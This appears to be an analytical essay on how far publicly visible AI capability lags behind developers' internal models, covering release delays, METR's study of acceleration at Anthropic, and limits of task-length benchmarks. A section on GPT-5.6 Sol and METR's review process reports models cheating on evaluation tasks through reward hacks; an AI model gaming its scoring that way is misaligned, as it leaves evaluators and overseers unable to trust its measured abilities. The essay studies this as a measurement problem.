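Developers may also have commercial motives that they are less likely to announce. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked 25 AI researchers, including 11 current or former employees of frontier AI companies, what developers would do with models that could contribute meaningfully to AI research. Interviewees gave several reasons to keep such models internal: preserving an advantage over competitors (12 interviews), limited computing power (10), and security or the risk of copying (6). Computing power matters because chips serving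 customers aren't available for research. One interviewee suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, in which case a company could gain more by using the model than by selling access to it.

Anthropic has given a competitive reason for withholding information, though not for withholding models. It told METR that it redacted parts of the November study to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

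The reason for a delay affects how long it lasts. A developer waiting for better safeguards or more chips can release the model once it has them, but one protecting a research advantage has more reason to wait as its models get better at research.

### Are the delays getting shorter?

Shlegeris argues that competition now pushes companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them, and that OpenAI probably could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. He concludes that employees learn about new capabilities only slightly before outsiders do. He estimates that access to a leading company's private information would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and says the median answer from employees he asked was similar.

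The 2.5 months are not an estimate of the release lag, because they also cover private knowledge about safety methods and company decisions, which Shlegeris considers more important than early knowledge of capabilities. He is also comparing employees with himself, and he hears rumours and talks to researchers at these companies all the time. Someone tracking AI progress who has to wait for test scores probably learns about new models later than he does.

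Acharya and Delaney argue that companies have more reason to keep models internal as the models become more useful for AI research, because selling access gives competitors the same advantage. The gap between internal and public models could therefore widen, and some models might never be released. Their example of an internal tool is Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and reserves for its engineers.

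A January 2025 essay in TIME had already warned of a widening gap between how AI appears to the public and what it can do, but the essay was mainly about inattention. OpenAI had announced o3's results in December 2024, and many news sites did not mention them.

The released models in the table give Shlegeris some support. GPT-4 came out seven months after pretraining, and o3 nearly four months after its announcement. In 2026, Fable 5 came out two and a half months after the first news of Mythos, and Astra began its rollout 27 days after OpenAI warned about its hacking ability. But the delays for the 2026 models are measured from a later point, when outsiders heard about them, which accounts for some of the apparent shortening.

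The unreleased models offer some support for Acharya and Delaney. Six of the nine models from 2026 had no general release by the last date in the table, compared with two of the six earlier ones. The increase may partly reflect better disclosure. Anthropic now publishes reports that cover unreleased models, METR has access to several companies, and Shlegeris notes that California requires developers to report every three months on the risks from models they use internally. The model that Anthropic left unreleased in 2022 appears in a METR study from 2026. Other developers may have had similar models in 2022 that nobody has disclosed.

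Both sides could also be right, because a shorter delay can hide more progress when progress is faster. A four-month delay now hides 4.7 ECI points, while a seven-month delay hid 3.5 when the ECI was rising more slowly. Shlegeris himself expects delays to grow again if one company pulls well ahead, because it would face less pressure to release its best models.

Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected more secrecy. Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release research-capable models, half expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave more qualified answers. On a broader question, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves.

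These numbers may overstate the wider field's expectations. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and seven of them had written papers that turned up in searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". The interviews also raised strong reasons for companies to release their models. Financial pressure came up in 10 interviews, and government action to stop companies keeping such models to themselves came up in 7. A start-up founder thought secrecy was less likely than people assumed, because holding a model back is expensive and companies have to show investors growing revenue.

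Events since then have been mixed. According to The Indian Express, METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI, so the company's models now seem to meet the interview study's definition of research-capable. Anthropic kept Model 2 internal but released Fable 5 and later, if Mowshowitz is right, a weaker variant of Model 3. One interviewee had predicted something similar, saying that companies would keep their largest models internal and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate them.

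### Pausing training and pausing release

The safety pauses of 2026 could narrow or widen the gap between the best models developers have and the best they have released. The gap narrows when a developer pauses training but keeps releasing finished models, and widens when it pauses releases but keeps training.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks without any progress would set the true frontier back by about half a point. The actual effect was probably smaller, because the pause covered only part of OpenAI's training and did not apply to other companies.

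Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could have a larger effect. If it would have been the best released model, trackers fall about 1.2 points further behind with each month of delay, unless a rival releases a comparable model.

Some pauses also stopped testing, so they could both slow the frontier and make it harder to see. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic's August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a halt to external cybersecurity evaluations and a pause of several weeks in some higher-risk training.

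At Anthropic, holding back releases seems to have mattered more than slowing development. Axios reported in August that the company was withholding Model 2 but not slowing development broadly. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace of improvement on 12 September, during METR's 11-week study. The acceleration METR found doesn't rule out a brief slowdown at Anthropic after his call, because a few slower weeks would barely change a trend measured from October 2025.

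### Why recent delays look too short

Averages of known release lags tend to be too low. Outsiders can calculate a lag only after a model comes out, so recently finished models with long delays are still missing from the data. Statisticians call this right truncation.

Suppose developers finish three models every month. One comes out after 2 months, one after 6 and one after 12, so the average lag is 6.7 months. Of the 18 models finished in the last six months, the 12 with lags of 6 or 12 months are still hidden, as are the two newest with a lag of 2 months. Outsiders can see only the other four, which all came out after 2 months, so they calculate an average lag of 2 months.

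Comparing older and newer models then produces a false trend:

| When developers finished the models | Models finished | Released so far | Average lag of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 18 months ago | 18 | 18 | 6.7 months |
| 6 to 12 months ago | 18 | 12 | 4 months |
| Last 6 months | 18 | 4 | 2 months |

Releases seem to be getting much faster, although developers have not changed their behaviour. The same effect could make Shlegeris's case look stronger than it is. A model that a company finished in 2025 and still keeps secret is evidence against his case, but nobody outside the company can count it.

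Grouping models by release date gives the correct average lag as long as developers finish models at a steady rate. In the example, 18 models come out in any six-month period, six with each lag, so their average lag is the correct 6.7 months. If developers finish more models each year, those with short lags come from larger, more recent batches and pull the average down. When the real cases are grouped by release date, lags still seem shorter in 2026, but most of the recent lags are known only as minimums.

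Known but unreleased models also help in estimating the lag. Anthropic finished Model 2 in July and had not released it by 5 November, so if it is released, the lag will be longer than three months. Statisticians call this a censored observation and can include it in an estimate using the methods medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends. Leaving such models out would make the average lag too low.

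### Adjusting for reports that have not arrived

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they count cases of a disease. Someone who fell ill last week may not appear in the official figures for several weeks, so the latest counts are too low. Epidemiologists use older cases, for which the reports have arrived, to work out what share normally arrives within a given time. They then scale up the recent counts:

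estimated cases = cases reported so far / share normally reported by now

In the example, older records show that a third of models come out within two months of being finished and no more appear until the sixth month. Outsiders should therefore have seen a third of the models that developers finished between two and six months ago. They have seen four, so they would estimate 4 / (1/3) = 12, which is correct. None of the models from the last two months has come out, so outsiders have no count to scale up. Epidemiologists would assume that the earlier rate had continued. That adds three models for each of the two months and brings the total to 18, which is also correct.

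This method needs many cases and a fairly stable pattern of delays. AI releases provide only about a dozen cases with uncertain dates, too few to estimate the shares reliably, and the safety delays of 2026 may have changed the pattern. Matching finished models to released products is also difficult. METR understands that Anthropic's internal codenames differ from the ones it shared for the study.

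A developer can disclose a model without releasing it, but disclosure also takes time. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August report came out on the 14th, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) refers to "July 15th models", which suggests a cutoff about a month before publication. If this pattern holds, a model finished just after a cutoff will take four to seven months to appear in a report. The average model would wait two and a half to four months.

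Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its coverage of unreleased models, but anyone tracking AI progress also needs test scores. Xataka reported that Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it did not plan to release the model. METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the apparent cutoff. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

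The epidemiologists' adjustment can't account for models that developers never reveal. Suppose the developers in the example also finish a fourth model every month and never reveal it. Outsiders see the same releases and calculate the same shares, so they still estimate 18 models for the last six months, although the true number is 24. Older records don't help, because the secret models are missing from those too.

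Epidemiologists can look for unreported infections by testing a random sample of people for antibodies. The closest equivalent for AI would be giving an inspector access to a developer's complete list of models. METR's study at Anthropic was a step toward this, and its list included the unreleased model from 2022. But Anthropic refused a small number of METR's data requests and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check whether the list is complete.

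## How much higher the unreleased models score

Outsiders have twice been able to compare Anthropic's unreleased models with its released ones on a single scale, the AECI, which Anthropic builds partly from its own benchmarks. In April 2026, Anthropic published scores for Mythos Preview while limiting access to selected customers. In November, METR published an assessment that used scores for several models Anthropic had kept internal. Both comparisons show how far Anthropic's best models were ahead of its products, but they are less informative about its lead over other companies.

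### Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic's chart shows Claude Opus 4.6 at about 153 on the AECI and Mythos Preview at about 161, though both scores are read from the chart by eye and could be off by a point or so. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the company's best score rose by about eight points in 61 days. Mythos Preview also completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours.

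Anthropic's models were already improving, so some of that rise would have happened anyway. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the technical report that accompanied the model, Anthropic estimated how much. It fitted a straight line to eight of its leading models up to Opus 4.6, which gave a slope of 13.6 points a year, and measured how far the next two models were above the line. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it:

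5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only about 1.0 point above the trend line. Anthropic considered that within the normal error.

The five-month figure compares Mythos Preview with the score the trend predicted for a new model that day. Anthropic's level bias compares it with the best model the company had released. On 7 April that was Opus 4.6, which scored about eight points lower, equal to seven months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, narrowed the gap to about 4.5 points, or four months. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line's 7 April value, and Opus 4.7 scored 1.3 points above it, including the roughly 0.3 points the line rose in those nine days.

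That April, the only evidence of acceleration at Anthropic came from a model that the public couldn't use. Opus 4.7, which was released, continued the old trend, so anyone who counted only released models would have seen no acceleration.

How large the change was depended on where the faster period was assumed to begin. Anthropic fitted one slope before a chosen model and another after it, and published the results for two choices:

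| Faster period begins with | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after (points a year) | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The two earlier slopes are almost identical, but the later ones differ because they spread a similar rise over different lengths of time. A slope of 28.8 points a year means a rise of about 11 points in the four and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. A slope of 67.4 points a year means a rise of about 11 points in the two months after Opus 4.6. Dividing the eight-point difference on the chart by two months gives a third slope of 48 points a year, about three times the old rate.

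Because there are so few models after the break, the later slope depends largely on Mythos Preview's score and date. According to the model's system card, Anthropic's staff could use an early version from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Using that date without also moving Opus 4.6's date would more than triple the rate of 48 points a year. Anthropic cautioned that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

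Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research. The people involved confirmed in interviews with the company that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models available at the time, but Anthropic kept the details secret. Leaked information also suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier of models larger than Opus. A one-time increase in size would produce a jump in capability, and progress could then return to its old speed. If so, Mythos is strong evidence about Anthropic's level bias in April but weak evidence about its rate of progress afterwards.

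### How soon rivals caught up

Mythos Preview's lead over the industry as a whole was much shorter than five months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro the same month, and it eventually scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than the outsiders had estimated for Mythos Preview.

The gap also closed quickly in cybersecurity, the field that had most worried Anthropic. *How good is Mythos?* reports that GPT-5.5 tied with Mythos Preview on all the cybersecurity evaluations run by the UK's AI Security Institute. These included the institute's broader challenges, although some commentators thought GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview only on narrow tasks. On CyberGym, a benchmark that Anthropic considered more informative than standard hacking exercises, Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher than a publicly available OpenAI model.

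Microsoft tested Mythos Preview on its own benchmark, CTI-REALM-50, and the model scored almost exactly what the existing trend predicted. A model can therefore be far above its developer's trend and still be roughly on the industry's trend.

These comparisons put a limit on Mythos Preview's lead over rivals' released models, but they don't show its lead over rivals' best models, because OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 before releasing it. The two companies may have been about equal when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, or OpenAI may have had a better model. If it did, the industry's level bias was larger than Anthropic's scores alone could show.

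### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic shared AECI and other benchmark scores for its internal models, along with sample tasks. It also provided data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them. METR interviewed about 15 people, within an agreed scope that excluded the most sensitive topics.

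METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, who it believed were the company's best-informed researchers on measuring AI-driven acceleration. The two employees collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. Their help probably made the numbers easier to interpret, but it also made METR dependent on the company it was assessing. The Indian Express reported that METR described its flow of information as relatively narrow. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The AECI scores are therefore Anthropic's measurements, which METR examined and analysed.

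METR estimates that those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, which means that Anthropic made about two years of progress at its earlier rate in one year. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, takes METR's later trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If the earlier rate was 15, METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times gives a current rate of between 22.5 and 42 points a year.

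That interval covers the uncertainty in one version of the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR tried other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 times, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times. Drawing also on interviews and internal data, METR concluded overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on adding computing power. Most of the staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the evidence, though some disagreement remained.

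METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from expanding its training compute faster than before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

The result depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. According to Infobae, METR warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, the same recent progress would be a 1.45-fold acceleration instead of a 1.9-fold one. The AECI also focuses on tasks with easily checked answers, where AI may be improving faster than in messier work. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the AECI had at times grown more slowly than the models' practical impact.

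The exact figure matters under Anthropic's safety rules because its Responsible Scaling Policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. The public evidence can't confirm this, since METR's range of plausible values extends well below a doubling.

### What Anthropic removed

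METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR published its main conclusions about risk without most of its best evidence, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

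The redactions left the AECI chart in place, so readers can see the scores behind the growth estimate. They have much less evidence about what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue. For example, one Anthropic researcher gave METR a favoured explanation, but readers can tell from the published quotation only that it was a non-AI factor. They would need to know what that factor was to check METR's estimate of 80% for AI.

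Public debate has therefore centred on the AECI, which may not have been the evidence that persuaded METR. Publishing all the evidence would have let others judge it for themselves, though it might not have ended the disagreement, since researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine the redacted evidence into one account. METR acknowledged that the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

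Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, carried by ETV Bharat, he argued that helping other developers go faster would increase the risks that worried METR. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

### How far ahead the internal models were

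The Haiku 5.5 system card, which left out the newest internal models, gives an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR gives 1.9 times. With an earlier rate of 15 points a year, these come to about 26 and 29 points a year. The newer models therefore add about three points to Anthropic's estimated progress over a full year, equal to between five and six weeks of progress at the faster rate.

dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart in several ways and noticed that two internal models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, each shared a date with a public model. The internal models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public ones. The table converts these gaps, and the two from April, into time. It uses METR's baseline of about 15 points a year for the old slope, which is slightly steeper than the 13.6 in the Opus 4.7 system card.

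| Comparison on the AECI | Gap in points | At the old slope, 15 a year | At the new slope, 29 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, 7 April | About 8 | 6.4 months | 3.3 months |
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, nine days later | About 4.5 | 3.6 months | 1.9 months |
| Model 2 and early Model 3, each with the public model of the same date | 1.6 to 1.7 | Nearly 6 weeks | 3 weeks |

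The old slope shows how long the extra progress would have taken Anthropic before it sped up. The new slope is better for estimating how far behind the public is now, because it reflects Anthropic's current pace.

The three-week gaps are probably not release lags. dprkay takes the shared dates to mean that each internal model and its public counterpart were different versions of the same pretrained model. If so, the gaps measure how much stronger the version Anthropic kept was than the one it released. They could persist even if Anthropic released a version of each model immediately after training, as long as it always kept the better one.

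Anthropic finished training Model 4 after the other two, and it scored well enough that dprkay assumes it belongs to the larger Mythos tier. Each point of its lead over the best released model equals just under two weeks of progress at the new slope and about three and a half weeks at the old one. A four-point lead, for instance, would put the best released model about seven weeks behind at the new slope, or a little over three months behind at the old one.

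### Can outsiders see the acceleration without the internal models?

In response to METR's report, the commentator Peter Wildeford argued that the acceleration in AI progress is visible only when the companies' internal models are included. Mowshowitz claimed only that the internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no lasting acceleration.

A jump adds a fixed number of points to every later model, while an acceleration adds more points as time passes. Both can be written in one formula, where J is the size of the jump and c is the increase in the slope:

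score = old trend + J + c × years since the change

c is zero if there was only a jump, and J is zero if there was only an acceleration. In April the two explanations fitted about equally well, because Anthropic had just one model after the supposed change that was clearly above the old trend. Their predictions differ more as time passes, because a jump of 5.8 points is still 5.8 points a year later, whereas an acceleration from 15 to 29 points a year puts models 14 points above the old trend after a year. Models 2, 3 and 4 are useful evidence because they are among the latest on the chart.

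Wildeford's claim is too strong for the evidence in November. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times without its newest internal models, and including them raised the estimate only to 1.9. His claim fits April much better, when released models showed no acceleration but Mythos Preview did. Anthropic's public models then improved quickly, and by September the released Opus 5.5 was close to the trend line for Mythos models. People who could see the stronger models had evidence of the acceleration several months before outsiders, who eventually found much of it in the released models.

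dprkay argues for both a jump and an acceleration. Adding a jump at Mythos and leaving out the smaller Sonnet models gives a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. In another version, the faster slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, and the figure rises to 1.69. The delay allows for the time researchers need to learn to use a better model and train its successor. On this account, Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached about twice the old rate only recently.

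This would explain why Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7 even though Anthropic announced them nine days apart, which METR's single change of slope does not explain. If Opus 4.7 was a smaller model, the difference in size would produce such a gap. METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, which seems to count against this explanation. But dprkay suggests that METR may only have ruled out faster growth in compute as the reason for the steeper slope, which would leave room for a single jump due to size.

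Scores for the models outside the Mythos line, many of them released, rise by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line's 27 to 29. The difference can't last, because the weaker models would soon overtake the stronger ones. In April, Opus 4.7 was about 4.5 points behind Mythos Preview, a gap that would close in about seven to nine months at these rates.

dprkay thinks that Anthropic may have been using Mythos to train its smaller models, a technique called distillation, which would let them catch up. A tracker that followed only the smaller models during this period would overestimate the speed of Anthropic's frontier, even while underestimating its level. This is the opposite of the error Wildeford describes.

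The decimal places in these fits overstate their certainty. The fits come from redrawn versions of a published chart, include few models from after the change, and depend on which models the analyst leaves out. dprkay also says the pattern could be noise that happens to match what people expected.

### Reasoning models and the earlier acceleration

Data from public models alone also show an acceleration, but with a much earlier start than METR finds. Epoch AI finds that the ordinary ECI began rising faster with the first reasoning models in September 2024. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. In a broader study of four measures, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three and attributed it to reasoning models.

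Reasoning training might also explain some of what METR found later at Anthropic. The benefits came gradually because developers had to build suitable training tasks and increase the computing power they used for reinforcement learning over time. If Anthropic gained more from this work in late 2025 than it had before, its models could have improved faster without AI doing much of the research. This would fit METR's view that other factors played a large role at the start of the acceleration.

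The explanation is weaker for the second half of 2026, when METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. It also doesn't fully explain the timing. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes more than a year of reasoning models, and the later rise in Anthropic's pace still needs explaining. Outsiders can't settle the question from the public report because many of Anthropic's redactions are in the evidence on causes.

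### One company's speed and the industry's

A company's progress can accelerate without the industry's frontier accelerating if the company is catching up with a rival or overtaking one. Epoch's public data suggest that this explains much of the difference between Anthropic's trend and the industry's. The best ECI score rose from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, or about 15 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, again about 15 points a year, with no sign that the rate had doubled.

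Scores for Anthropic's released models did start rising faster on the same index. They rose from 130 for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 155.0 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about 15 points a year, and then by 7.5 points in the four months to Fable 5, or 22 points a year. The second rate is very uncertain because each score could be off by about three points. If the errors are independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 35 points a year. Still, the AECI also shows a speedup, and this one comes from released models on an index Anthropic doesn't control.

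When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR offered two possible reasons, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of its rapid progress since then only corrects for those low scores, and 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, so their scores overstate their models' abilities. In that case, including those models could hide a real acceleration.

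Unreleased models could bias the 1.4 figure in either direction. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so it presumably left out the other companies' best internal models. If progress at those companies was also accelerating internally, 1.4 is too low. But if the latest models in the data were Anthropic's internal ones and the earlier ones were mostly released models, part of the apparent acceleration could come from switching to models that outsiders would normally see later. McCandlish said Anthropic began arranging the study because it expected its progress to keep accelerating, so the results are also a poor guide to companies that have not invited outside assessors.

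## Why task-length tests can miss the frontier even with access

A public score can be inaccurate even when an outside evaluator can test the model. A time horizon can be missing or too low because the evaluator never had access to the model, had access but published the result later, or used tasks too easy to measure what the model could do. Wider access helps only with the first problem, while the other two require faster testing and harder tasks.

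### Missing models and late results

Anthropic's internal models are an example of missing access. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez writes that three of them were better than any the public had seen. But their scores came from Anthropic's own tests, so METR could not use them to estimate time horizons.

METR may also have access to a model without publishing a horizon for it. METR had access to internal models at four companies for the risk study described in its *Progress Report* (2026), but its policy is to publish a horizon once the model is public and it has an estimate it can defend. Mythos Preview was an exception to this policy.

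Testing takes at least one to two weeks. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. It then runs the model six independent times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers check whether the model had a large enough budget of tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. They also look for reward hacks, in which a model passes by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

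The time METR takes to add a model to its chart after release has varied a lot. It added OpenAI's o3 the day it was released, Claude Opus 4.6 after 15 days, and GPT-5.2 after about two months.

METR evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and published the result on 8 May, five to ten weeks later. By then, some experts had already answered a forecasting survey conducted that spring. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by between a quarter and a half during such a delay. The error from the delay is small compared with the uncertainty in the result itself.

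### Models that pass nearly every task

METR estimated a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in its collection were that long, and when METR added the model, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Lee reports that the hardest tasks take people about 30 hours, so METR could reach 55 hours only by extending the fitted curve beyond its data.

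A simplified example shows why the upper limit is so uncertain. Suppose a model attempts five tasks, each 16 hours long, and its chance of success follows METR's logistic curve with β = 1, where β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon that best fits the results is 16 hours multiplied by the number of passes and divided by the number of failures:

| Tasks passed | Best estimate of the 50% horizon |
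|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 24 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 64 hours |
| 5 of 5 | No upper limit |

A model with a 16-hour horizon would pass all five tasks only 3% of the time, compared with 33% for a 64-hour horizon and 74% for a 256-hour horizon. A perfect score is therefore good evidence against a short horizon but no evidence against an extremely long one.

The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. If β were 0.5 instead of 1, passing four of the five tasks would give an estimated horizon of 256 hours instead of 64. METR's full collection includes many shorter tasks, which help to estimate β, but they provide little information about the upper limit because a very strong model passes nearly all of them whatever its exact horizon.

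METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave an earlier model, Opus 4.5, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

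Time horizon estimates barely distinguish Mythos Preview from its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's interval lies entirely within Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours, although Anthropic scored Mythos Preview about eight points higher on the AECI.

The ceiling can also hide growth. Suppose the true frontier horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, while a tracker records every new model as "at least 16 hours". After a year the true horizon is 128 hours, eight times the recorded minimum. A plot that treated this minimum as an estimate would show no progress, even if METR had tested every model on the day its training ended.

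The 80% horizon is less affected because it is shorter. The author and investor Ramez Naam puts it at four hours for Mythos Preview in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR has more tasks around that length, so it can keep tracking the 80% horizon after the 50% horizon has exceeded the range its tasks can measure. But a few failures on easy tasks can change the 80% horizon considerably.

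### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR's task-length estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider any of the three robust.

A model's estimated horizon can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores cheated runs. In the five-task example, suppose a model solves three tasks honestly, fails one and cheats on one. Its estimated horizon is 24 hours if the evaluator counts the cheated run as a failure, 48 hours if they leave it out and 64 hours if they count it as a success. A single run can matter this much because so few tasks are long enough to test the model.

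None of these rules is right in every case. Counting a cheated run as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success overstates its ability if it couldn't. Leaving out cheated runs works only if the remaining tasks are about as hard as the ones on which the model cheated.

For comparison, if horizons double every four months, a four-month release lag makes the visible horizon half the true one. The next table converts the other ranges into months at the same doubling rate.

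| Source of the difference | Highest figure divided by lowest | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Four-month release lag | 2 | 4 months |
| 95% interval for Mythos Preview | 6.5 | 11 months |
| 95% interval for Opus 4.6 | 13 | 15 months |
| Scoring of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol | At least 24 | More than 18 months |

How Sol's cheating was scored therefore made more than four times as much difference as a four-month lag. Analysts could not tell from METR's June figures whether Sol was ahead of Mythos Preview or behind it. On Epoch's index, Sol scored 161.1, almost the same as the outsiders' estimate for Mythos Preview, so the very high horizons are weak evidence of a large lead.

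### METR's longer tasks

METR had been working on harder tasks since at least January, when METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged collection had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. Another weakness was that METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

Measuring longer tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take on work lasting several weeks, since they might have to leave their jobs to do it.

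Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November 2026 extended the measurements for public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than the original ones. Success on most of the older tasks can be checked automatically. The new ones include tasks related to AI research that depend heavily on judgement and are closer to choosing a research direction than to fixing a program.

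*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a week. The length of task that models could finish, called their horizon, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, would have grown to about 41 hours by September, when OpenAI began releasing Astra. That is close to a 40-hour week, but the match is weak evidence of a steady trend because 16 hours was only a minimum for Mythos Preview.

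The models did worse on judgement. METR asked them to design AI evaluations for its researchers to use, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but thought researchers needed to do much more work to understand these abilities.

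METR included only a few judgement tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Longer tasks can extend the range of programming ability a test measures, but evaluators would still lack a reliable way to score work on which experts disagree.

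The work-week figure also depends on METR's estimates of how long people would take, since it did not time people on most of the new tasks. METR ran its own robustness checks, and an outside analysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. At a four-month doubling time, that is nearly five months of progress. METR normally averages only the successful human attempts, and taking the failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

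METR's human times may also be too long. The people it hires come to each task with little background knowledge, and METR expects that professionals who know the project would finish sooner. Compared with those professionals' times, its horizons would be too high.

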